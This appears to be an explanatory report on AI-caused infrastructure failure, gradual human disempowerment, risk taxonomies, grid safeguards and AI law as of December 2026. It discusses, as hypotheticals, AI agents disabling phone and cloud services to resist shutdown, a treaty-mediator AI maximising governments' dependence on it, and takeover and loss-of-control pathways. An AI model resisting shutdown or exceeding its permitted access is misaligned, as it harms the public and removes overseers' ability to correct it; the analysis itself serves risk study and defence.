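Waiting to switch off the AI can look sensible every year and still be a mistake. Suppose switching it off would cause harm C, and leaving it on carries a 5% chance each year of a blackout ten times as harmful. The expected harm from waiting one year is 0.5C (5% × 10C), which is less than C, so a government that looks only one year ahead will wait. Over 20 years, the expected harm adds up to 10C. C also grows in the meantime, as the operator closes more of its spare power stations.

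Trying to regain control from AI systems could cause a blackout, and fear of a blackout could stop people from trying, even if one never happened.

But even if a sudden shutdown is impossible, a gradual one may not be. Conventional software has helped to balance grids for decades, and the operator could keep it in working order. The government could also withdraw the AI one region at a time while it built new reserves, which would be expensive but not disastrous. It could switch to another supplier's AI, though that would fix the bias without ending the dependence on AI. For the loss to be permanent, something would also have to prevent a gradual shutdown, such as the political influence of AI companies or a lack of engineers.

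The situations in the later rows of the table are also some way off. Most of the AI uses in CISA's guidance for utilities are predictions, alerts and recommendations, which a utility can still operate without.

### Jedlička's objection

Each of these mechanisms pushes in the same direction. Jedlička objects to this in both Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms. He accuses both of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people may or may not walk through.

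One thing he finds missing is how people interpret AI's effects. The public may turn against AI if it blames AI for job cuts that bad management caused. Experts disagree about whether AI will bring abundance or extinction, and each view can attract a following and change policy long before anyone knows which is correct.

How people interpret technological change can lead them to mobilise and come into conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or independence to it. Personal relationships with AI could draw people to both sides, as some grow attached to AI companions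 and defend them while others feel that AI restricts their freedom and rebel.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, which he thinks is more likely than all of humanity declining together. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over both AI and public debate, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. Early choices can also be hard to reverse, as with the British law of 1846 that settled a conflict over railway gauges.

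Resistance lowers g in the earlier formula. If each point the AI companies gain would bring them 1.1 more but provokes opposition that takes back 0.3, g falls from 1.1 to 0.8. An initial gain of one point then grows to five in total instead of growing without limit.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest, but argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. Jedlička's own examples are also less encouraging than they first seem, since the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. He accepts that a failed revolt can entrench the people in power, perhaps permanently. He also allows that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before a revolt interrupts it, and that people could still lose control of AI for good.

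Most resistance in 2026 addressed problems other than the loss of human influence. The AI employees' letter to Washington was about pacing automated research. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Australia is considering an AI safety law after the Medicare breach. None of these would keep people in the jobs and offices that give them influence. Union agreements come closer. Hollywood writers won limits on how studios use AI by striking in 2023, but the studios still needed them then.

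Public protest has included hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Jedlička judges current protests too small to halt the spread of AI. Local campaigns against data centres may have more effect, since every use of AI needs computing power. Residents usually object to electricity bills, water use or noise, so a company can carry on by addressing those objections or building elsewhere. Such campaigns could still cause delays that help people who want more time for other reasons.

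### Whether resistance would have to succeed everywhere

Kulveit and colleagues have a strong reply to Jedlička, based on competition. Limits on AI cost money, and the more they cost, the more companies and governments gain by evading them. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least say. Take two economies of equal size, one of which limits AI and grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 8%. After 20 years, the second is more than three times as large and can afford a much bigger army. Activity has already moved in response to limits on data centres. Singapore paused approvals for new ones in 2019, and many developers went to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Singapore began approving them again in 2022.

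The resistance would also have to last. If ten major powers each have a 90% chance of keeping their limits for a decade, the chance that all ten do so is 35%. Over five decades it is about 0.5%.

That calculation makes the reply look stronger than it is. It assumes that each country decides independently, but a treaty with inspections would make it easier for countries to hold out together. It also counts a single defection as total failure, but a country with a third of its rival's output can still govern itself, as many small countries do today beside much larger neighbours. And a government gains by handing decisions to AI only while the AI serves it. Its leaders would have a selfish reason to stop if they saw that they were losing power, although they might see it too late.

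The reply also applies in reverse, because permanent disempowerment would have to hold everywhere and for good. Suppose that each decade there is a 10% chance that people somewhere regain control and keep it. The chance of this happening at least once in 300 years is about 96%. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 19%. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether regaining control gets harder with time. Skill loss and dependence on AI for electricity or water would make it harder each year that nobody acted. Public opinion is less predictable and could turn against AI as people began to feel what they had lost.

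## How the existential-risk literature separates and connects the two outcomes

Infrastructure failure and disempowerment can each make the other worse, but researchers who classify AI risks often put them in different categories. Most classifications sort catastrophes by cause, so a blackout may belong in several categories because it can begin with a typing error, an attack or a runaway agent. Gradual disempowerment mostly falls into the category for harms that nobody in particular causes.

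### What each classification asks

In 2019, most analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this division captures only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or a system malfunctions. They proposed also looking at structure, meaning how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology.

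Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

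By the same reasoning, a blackout that looks like an accident may have a structural cause, such as pressure to cut control room staff. Gradual disempowerment is almost entirely structural, because it doesn't require a malfunction or bad intentions.

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks into four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. Infrastructure failure could come from any of them. Loss of human influence without a takeover fits best under the AI race, because competition drives it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses three groups: malicious use, which includes cyberattacks; malfunctions, which include unreliable systems and loss of control; and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and human autonomy. It therefore puts an AI takeover in a different group from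 the slower processes that could lead to a similar loss of influence.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, ask who was responsible and what they intended. Their classification is a series of questions about the people who created the AI:

1. Was one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating it? If not, the problem is diffuse responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, its effect was bigger than expected.
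3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it turned out worse than expected.
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they were wilfully indifferent.
5. Did they act for a state? If so, this is state weaponisation, and if not, criminal weaponisation.

Critch and Russell's scheme covers every possible case, but they admit that this alone doesn't make it useful. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Their questions are more useful because the answers suggest whom a policy should target.

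The answers don't separate infrastructure failure from disempowerment, however. The "flash crash" of 2010 was a sudden failure with diffuse responsibility, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market. One of Critch and Russell's stories describes the opposite, a slow loss of control caused by one company's product. In the story, governments use an AI mediator to negotiate treaties, and the mediator learns to maximise how much they use it. It settles small disputes to please the staff while making the treaties more complex, until the governments depend on it to handle foreign affairs.

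Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, pay more attention to what a disaster hits than to what starts it. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is how much the two come into contact. If a faulty AI update reaches the world's power grids, the update is the hazard, the lack of a manual fallback is a vulnerability, and exposure depends on how many utilities install the update. Nobody can put meaningful units on these quantities, so the formula is more useful as a reminder to look at all three than as a calculation.

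Liu and colleagues also ask how vulnerabilities and exposures arise. Some come from human nature or from humanity's place in space and time. Others come from a failure to act, as when a utility lets its manual skills lapse, or from badly designed action. People create a few on purpose, for example by building a secret way into a phone network. Liu and colleagues conclude that an existential catastrophe doesn't require a hazard big enough to destroy civilisation directly, because smaller hazards could cause one if society were vulnerable enough. They call such catastrophes "boring apocalypses".

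### Four outcomes compared

The differences between infrastructure failure and gradual disempowerment are easier to see next to two other outcomes, AI takeover and the concentration of power in a few people who use AI to control everyone else. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) treats takeover, power concentration and "systemic control loss" as separate routes to existential catastrophe. In systemic control loss, which is close to gradual disempowerment, competition leads people to delegate more and more to AI until it makes the central decisions. The entries in this table are judgements about typical cases, and each has exceptions.

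| | Infrastructure failure | Gradual disempowerment | AI takeover | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds to days, though the weaknesses may build up for years | Years to decades | Possibly days, possibly years | Months in a coup, decades through markets |
| Need for misaligned AI | None | Disputed | Yes, because the AI acts against human wishes | None, and obedient AI makes it easier |
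| Visibility | Obvious, though the cause may not be | Low, because each step can look like an improvement | Possibly hidden until it succeeds | Often visible, but censorship can hide it |
| Reversibility | Usually good, unless something keeps survivors from rebuilding | Gets worse as skills and fallbacks disappear | Very poor if the AI can resist shutdown | Poor if rulers no longer need workers or soldiers |
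| Who could stop it | Utilities, regulators and repair crews | Many governments and companies acting together | Mainly AI developers and governments, beforehand | Courts, voters, soldiers and rival states, while they still have leverage |

Successful alignment work would make an AI takeover less likely, but it could also help a dictator by giving him an army that never refuses an order. It wouldn't stop an engineer from misconfiguring a grid controller. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that everyone could lose power only if AI stayed moderately misaligned for years. If that is right, alignment would also prevent most of the danger of gradual disempowerment.

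One outcome can also lead to another. Bales argues that concentrated power makes a takeover easier, because an AI working for a very powerful ruler starts with a lot of power and has few people to displace. He mentions a similar explanation for why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, which is that a single strike could capture much of the power in the south, while many groups shared power in the north. The analogy is loose because disease and local allies also helped the Spanish. His argument about delegation is stronger. If AI systems already run most of society, they have little left to seize, so a takeover might need less capable and less power-seeking AI than people usually assume.

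### Three cases that are hard to classify

In the first case, an engineer enters a wrong limit in an AI grid controller, and the controller blacks out a region. This looks like an accident, and the International AI Safety Report would probably call it a malfunction. Hendrycks and colleagues would put it under organisational failures, but if the utility had skipped a review to keep up with competitors, their AI race category would fit better. Critch and Russell's questions suit this case poorly because they concern the AI's creators, and the utility made the mistake. The case counts as wilful indifference if the vendor knew such mistakes were likely and sold the controller without a check for them, and as an AI turning out worse than expected if the vendor didn't know.

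The word "accident" is disputed. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant argues that harm caused by negligence is not an accident, even if nobody intended it. Much of the existential risk from AI might then be neither accident nor misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents". He thinks "structural" sounds more like an excuse than "accident" does, because it suggests that no person or organisation did anything wrong. In the grid case, the choice of word could affect whether a regulator investigates the utility or only the software.

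In the second case, a swarm of AI agents learns that its developer plans to shut it down, and it disables phone and cloud services to prevent the shutdown. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' category of rogue AI and the International AI Safety Report's category of loss of control. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, it would be an accident, because the AI behaves in a way nobody intended. Bales also uses "accident" for harm from AI that competently pursues bad goals. The word can cover a deliberate attack by an AI because it refers to what people intended. Critch and Russell's questions don't cover an AI's aims, so the swarm would probably fall into their "worse than expected" category.

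The swarm has caused an infrastructure failure, but this becomes a takeover only if the swarm goes on to seize control. If the developer stops trying to shut it down because another attempt would cut off hospitals, people have lost some control even though the swarm does not govern anything. No known incident has gone this far. OpenAI's agents knocked out an internal service in July 2026, but they did so as a side effect of their work, not to avoid shutdown.

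In the third case, a government responds to a long blackout by using AI to ration electricity, direct the police and decide who gets fuel, then keeps the system after the power returns. If ministers use it to silence opponents, this counts as malicious use under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which includes surveillance and censorship that concentrate power. Critch and Russell would call it state weaponisation only if the AI's creators were acting for the state and intended harm. Their category would not cover a government that bought the system from a company and sincerely wanted to keep order.

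The outcome depends on whether the ministers are still in charge. If they can reject the system's advice and replace it, a small group has gained power over everyone else. If they sign whatever it recommends because they can't follow its reasoning or manage without it, they have lost power too. Citizens might not be able to tell the two cases apart, but an election that removes the ministers could solve only the first problem.

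The schemes disagree about these cases partly because their categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe never meant the structural category to replace the other two, and the Uber crash was an accident that also had structural causes. Overlap does little harm when people use the categories as a checklist, but it can do more when agencies divide their work by category, because each agency may assume that a borderline case belongs to another.

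### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) classifies catastrophes by how they develop. Her standard example of an abrupt, or decisive, catastrophe is an AI far more capable than people that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken a society until a triggering event brings it down.

She illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of all wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Democracies spy on their citizens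 much as dictatorships do. The world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc, and criminals can use household devices to attack power grids.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents at once:

1. The blackouts leave billions of people without power and disrupt essential services.
2. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and riots spread.
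3. People no longer trust official information, so efforts to restore order fail. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as well.
4. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

The accumulated harms make the attack so destructive. A simple threshold model, with invented numbers, shows how this might work. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and an attack on its grid has size 4. Each of five long-running harms reduces what the society can absorb by 20%. After four harms, it can still absorb a shock of 4.1 (10 × 0.8⁴) and survives the attack, but after the fifth it can absorb only 3.3, and the same attack destroys it.

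Preventing any one of the five harms would have saved this society, so none of them is the sole cause. In the model, the danger is easy to miss because each harm is survivable and the society looks much the same just before and just after it crosses the threshold. Real societies recover between shocks, and Kasirzadeh's own sketch of the process includes local recoveries.

Her scenario gives a reason why people might fail to repair a widespread blackout, which the bare infrastructure scenario lacks. It is less convincing on why the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 turned from a regional crisis into a global one. That is a good argument that a collapse could spread worldwide,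 but it doesn't explain why every surviving group would fail to rebuild over the following centuries.

Kasirzadeh's scenario also has a very large trigger, an attack that cuts off billions of people. GovAI thought that even a far smaller attack would be hard to organise. A smaller attack might be enough in a sufficiently weak society, but the argument would then depend more on the earlier harms, which nobody has measured together. Kasirzadeh suggests testing the idea with computer simulations and acknowledges that researchers still don't know which warning signs would show that a society was close to collapse.

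### The polycrisis argument

Bales develops a related argument with a different ending, based on the idea of a polycrisis, a set of crises that interact to cause more damage than they would separately. He argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will make each other much worse, and that together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He assumes that no single group dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and that no AI has unlimited ambitions. The process he describes can therefore start without a superintelligent AI.

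The second claim is the most important one. Bales supports it by describing how some harms could weaken society's ability to deal with the others:

- Unemployment and inequality could leave many ambitious people feeling shut out of the elite. They might try to overthrow it with the support of poorer people, and the resulting conflict would weaken the state.
- Frequent emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience. During the COVID-19 pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity left for anything else.
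- Wealthy people might have less reason to act because they could escape much of the harm. An outage at a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one.
- False information and rapid change could make it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

A cyberattack on a hospital could do more damage in a country that had just spent its emergency budget responding to another attack. Such effects are plausible, but Bales deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, such as better cyber defence or more capable government. He also acknowledges that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve attention, and compares his method to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail.

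The two arguments place infrastructure failure and disempowerment in opposite orders. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people's economic and political position deteriorates first, and an infrastructure failure then brings society down. In Bales's, blackouts and attacks on power grids are among the early harms that help exhaust society, which then loses control to AI systems or a small elite. Both sequences could happen, so protecting the grid could help prevent disempowerment, and keeping public institutions healthy could help a country survive a blackout.

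### Whether slow harms count as existential risks

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes. He calls it the decisive moment of human history, when humanity failed. Slow harms can still matter on this view as what Ord calls "risk factors", which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. A war between great powers is one example of a risk factor.

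For harms that weaken society before a disaster, these views differ mainly in how they classify the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a huge attack on power grids, and that such an attack has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse in a healthy society and a 5% chance in a weakened one. The existential risk is then 0.1% in the healthy society and 0.5% in the weakened one. Ord could attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to a risk factor and Kasirzadeh could attribute them to accumulation. On either view, restoring the weakened society to health would remove four-fifths of its risk, which an analyst who looked only at the attack would miss.

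The definition matters more for gradual disempowerment, which might never involve a disaster. Strictly, gradual disempowerment doesn't fit Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis either, because that hypothesis ends with a trigger and a collapse. It fits Bales' systemic control loss better. Ord's book also allows for dystopias that nobody wants, so the difficulty comes mainly from his insistence on a decisive moment.

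A slow process may have a decisive moment that nobody notices. For example, there would be no visible sign when the country that stopped training grid engineers lost its last chance to start again. But some processes may have no such moment. Suppose the chance that people keep control of their future falls by two percentage points a year, from 90% to 10% over 40 years. No single year stands out as the one in which humanity failed. On Greaves' definition of potential as expected value, the loss is just as great as if it had happened overnight. It would be odd to deny that this was an existential catastrophe just because it happened slowly.

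If any harm that might contribute to a collapse counts as an existential risk, though, the term is too broad to help anyone decide what to work on first. Kasirzadeh limits her claim to "critically significant" social risks but leaves others to set the thresholds. Until someone does, people can agree that slow harms could be existential and still disagree about whether online propaganda is an existential risk.

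### What the choice implies for priorities

People who expect a decisive catastrophe have reason to focus on the few developers that could build extremely capable AI. Kasirzadeh compares the appropriate controls to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risk, she favours a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole system. She wants both approaches, with equal attention to the two kinds of risk. Bales tentatively suggests limiting the concentration of power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate.

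These priorities can conflict. Central control over advanced AI could make a rogue system less likely while giving a few officials the kind of power that worries Bales. Liu and colleagues give the similar example of AI surveillance, which might stop someone from engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. If it revealed where other countries hide their nuclear weapons, it could also make nuclear war more likely. An agency responsible only for pandemics could count the system as a success without having to consider the other two effects.

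## Which safeguards would interrupt each pathway

Power and water companies can reduce the risk of infrastructure failure by changing how they install AI, often with methods they already use for other equipment. There is no such obvious place to intervene in gradual disempowerment, because it would come from millions of separate decisions to replace people with AI. Safeguards against it are less developed, and the law barely addresses it.

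### Keeping AI away from the controls

CISA recommends that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it persistent access to the control network. A server inside the plant copies sensor readings to a separate store, and the AI works from the copy. If an attacker takes over the AI, or an AI agent goes beyond its task, the AI has no permanent connection to the plant's breakers. Some plants enforce this with a data diode, a device that can physically carry signals in only one direction.

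One-way data transfer stops intruders, but it doesn't stop bad advice from the AI. The wrong demand forecast in the earlier example could have come from a model that received only copied data, and it would still have reached the power station through the schedule. One-way transfer also can't work where AI adjusts equipment directly, because its commands have to travel back in. CISA advises utilities to limit such active control unless a person takes part in the decisions. The software could request that person's approval whenever a proposed setting crosses a safety threshold or two sensors give conflicting readings.

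If the AI fails anyway, the equipment should revert to conventional automation or manual operation. CISA wants utilities to decide in advance what triggers the switch. For example, an operator might return to its old forecasting method whenever the AI's average error exceeds 5% for three days, a rule that would have caught the faulty forecast well before the lightning strike. CISA also suggests that utilities ask their suppliers for control over when AI features can be disabled, and find out whether the equipment can run without constant access to a supplier's cloud.

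### Different models and rehearsed recovery

These measures protect one utility at a time, so they do little about a flaw that many utilities share. In the earlier example of 20 grid operators, the region can cope with four wrong forecasts on the same day but not with a flaw in a model that all 20 use. Splitting the operators evenly between two unrelated models would halve the size of such a failure but double its frequency, and ten wrong forecasts would still be too many. With five models, each flaw would affect four operators, which is the most the region can handle. A rule requiring more than one supplier could therefore achieve little unless it also required enough models for the region's reserves to cover a flaw in any one of them.

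A utility can test its fallback by switching the AI off on purpose, preferably on a mild day with plenty of spare power. These drills would fit into existing practice in North America, where mandatory reliability standards already require grid operators to train staff to restore power after a blackout and to test recovery plans for important computer systems at least every 15 months. The drills would also keep staff in practice at working without AI. But a test on a mild day can't show whether the grid would meet peak demand without AI, so the operator would also have to simulate the hardest days.

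### Limiting what an agent can reach

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose limits for AI systems in general in *The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, or how strong those would have to be. The playbook therefore concentrates on conditions that people can set when they deploy a system:

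- Deployment context means what the system does and where. An AI that transcribes a military archive carries less risk than one that helps to choose targets, though both work for the army. The playbook treats critical infrastructure as high-stakes and rules out a few uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.
- Affordances are the system's means of acting, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code. Operators should withhold any that the task doesn't need.
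- Permissions determine what the system may do with those means. A maintenance agent might have permission to read records and draft work orders, but not to issue them.

Engineers have to enforce such limits technically, because an instruction alone didn't keep Anthropic's test models offline.

Stix and colleagues expect the limits to erode, because an AI with more access is more useful and future systems may persuade people to give them more. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI has enough capability and access that one malfunction could cause a loss of control. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, since well-aligned software can still malfunction in odd ways. For example, when users asked some older GPT models about the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

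The playbook concludes that most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control. But how soon that happens matters a great deal. A 0.1% chance each year adds up to about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000, so keeping the yearly chance low would be valuable even if nobody could make it zero.

### Why human approval can fail

Several of these safeguards rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, but sometimes there is no time. Most of the Iberian grid collapsed within seconds in 2025, too fast for anyone to approve a response. Even a minute can be too short. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

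People may also defer to a machine even when they have time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Control room staff do different work, but they would see far fewer errors from a good model than these radiologists did, which would probably make them trust it more.

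Such trust can even be reasonable. Suppose an AI is right about a yes-or-no decision 99.9% of the time, an operator working alone is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 98% of cases. An operator who always defers to the AI will therefore do better on average than one who trusts their own judgment, but will also approve all of the AI's mistakes, so requiring approval delays decisions without preventing any errors.

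Approval is more useful if the operator knows something the AI doesn't. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. A control room could similarly insert false recommendations, block them from reaching the equipment, and measure how many its staff catch.

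### Proposals against gradual disempowerment

For the slower pathway, Kulveit and colleagues begin with measurement. Governments already track labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues propose a separate figure for AI's share, which ordinary statistics would count as income from capital, together with rents and profits. They also suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how much popular media people still create, and how complex legislation has become. These measures could reveal a loss of human influence before people felt it. However, nobody knows which values should cause alarm, and some of the measures are ambiguous. Laws, for example, were growing more complex long before AI.

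Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, barring AI from owning assets, or taxing the revenue it generates. A tax would do more for incomes than for jobs. If a person costs $30 an hour and an AI costs $3, a 100% tax raises the AI's cost to only $6, and it would take a 900% tax to make the two equal. Kulveit and colleagues, who regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, would spend some of the tax revenue on subsidising human work in important sectors. That would preserve skills, but workers whose employers could easily manage without them would have little leverage, even if their wages were subsidised.

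"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, and a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. It also proposes AI "delegates" that would act for individuals. A delegate could read a 2,000-page bill overnight and tell a citizen how it would affect her pension. Delegates would help people keep up with automated institutions, but citizens would have to trust the companies that supplied them. The paper also suggests conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy, so that voters could compare forecasts before choosing.

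The least developed proposal is research on aligning whole institutions, or "ecosystem alignment". Kulveit and colleagues think it could draw on fields such as ecology and institutional economics, but they concede that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like.

They consider this research necessary because every AI system could do exactly what its user wants while society drifts away from what people want. Suppose 100 companies can each gain $1 million by replacing the staff who check their AI's decisions, but each replacement makes the wider economy less stable and costs every company $20,000. A loyal AI will correctly advise its company to go ahead, because the company gains a net $980,000. If all 100 follow this advice, each gains $1 million but loses $2 million.

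*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that people with loyal AI would see such a trap coming and negotiate a way out. In this example, they might well do so, because all 100 companies would be better off with a ban, and their AI systems could draft one and monitor compliance. The outcome depends on whether someone can enforce the agreement and whether the people who would be harmed take part in the negotiations. If the instability mostly hurt households, the companies would have no reason to negotiate. Alignment would then help the companies pursue their interests without giving households any more say, so it reduces the danger most for people who already have bargaining power.

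### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of "high-risk" AI for critical infrastructure to manage risks, keep logs, and design their systems for human oversight, but these rules don't apply yet. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement in a decision doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

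Some EU AI Act rules that were due to apply from August 2026 will now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the required standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, because the new date doesn't depend on when the remaining standards appear.

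Even then, the rules will cover only part of what a utility does with AI. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its operator is an officially designated "critical entity". An AI that monitors grid stability for anomalies would be high-risk, but one that forecasts demand would not, as long as other equipment handles the core safety functions. The forecast that led to a blackout in the earlier example would therefore probably fall outside the rules. This exemption has some logic because relays and alarms are supposed to contain a bad forecast, but such a forecast can also use up the safety margin they protect.

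Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption spares utilities from replacing working equipment. It also gives private operators a reason to install AI before the deadline and put off redesigning it.

In the United States, CISA's guidance is voluntary, and the main state laws regulate developers rather than utilities. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out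 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first set the act's harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

A rogue agent that blacked out a state could meet California's definition. A utility's own forecasting model would not, because it is far too small, and neither would a slow loss of human influence, because it involves no single incident.

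President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and it doesn't cover the utilities that use the companies' models.

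| Step | What would interrupt it | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a dangerous model | Testing, incident reports and outside audits | California's law and EU rules on general-purpose models; the White House accord is voluntary |
| A utility connects AI to equipment without enough protection | One-way data, human approval and automatic fallback | EU rules from December 2027, for safety functions only; voluntary guidance in the US |
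| Many operators share one flaw | Different models | Little for power and water; EU financial firms must assess their reliance on single technology suppliers |
| Nobody can restore service without AI | Drills and manual skills | General rules on grid recovery, not written for AI |
| Companies and states stop needing people | Limits on AI, taxes and stronger democratic institutions | No law aimed at this |
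| People can no longer reverse the change | Skills and fallbacks outside the utilities | No law aimed at this |

The AI Act affects some of the institutions that matter for gradual disempowerment. Its high-risk list includes AI used in recruitment, law enforcement and the courts. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) notes that, under the draft guidelines, an employment system may still be on the list even if a human formally makes the final decision. But these rules protect individuals from unsafe or unfair decisions. They don't limit how much work AI does overall, so a government could comply with all of them while AI took over most of its work.

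### When safeguards conflict

A national regulator with the power to license AI for power grids could reject poorly tested models and order every utility to disconnect a faulty one. But if it approved only one or two models, many utilities would share the same weaknesses, which using a variety of models is meant to prevent. An official who could switch off AI across the country would also have considerable power over anyone who depended on it, and attackers would want to gain control of the shutdown system.

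Dividing the authority reduces this problem. Suppose the switch works only if two of three separate bodies agree. If each has a 1% chance of misusing its vote, and they act independently, the chance of misuse falls from 1% with a single body to about 0.03%. If each is unreachable 10% of the time, the chance that the switch can't be used in an emergency also falls, from 10% to 2.8%. The drawback is the time needed to reach agreement, and the benefit disappears if one political party controls all three bodies.

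Requiring human approval can weaken defence, because an AI that has to wait for a person before isolating a hacked server may lose to an attacker whose AI needs no approval. A utility could let its AI disconnect office computers by itself but require approval for anything that affects the flow of water or electricity. The playbook's limits on permissions allow for this distinction, since they call for operators to weigh the benefits of reduced oversight against its risks.

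Delay also has a downside, because AI can improve forecasts and find security flaws. Suppose AI control would prevent ordinary outages that cost a country $1 billion a year, but would add a 0.1% yearly chance of a collapse costing $500 billion. The added risk costs $0.5 billion a year on average, so waiting would do more harm than good. At 0.3%, the risk costs $1.5 billion a year, so waiting is better. It would take centuries of operation to tell which probability is right. Utilities can keep some of the benefits by delaying only active control. An AI that reads copied data can still forecast demand and search for flaws, though it can't balance thousands of batteries from minute to minute.

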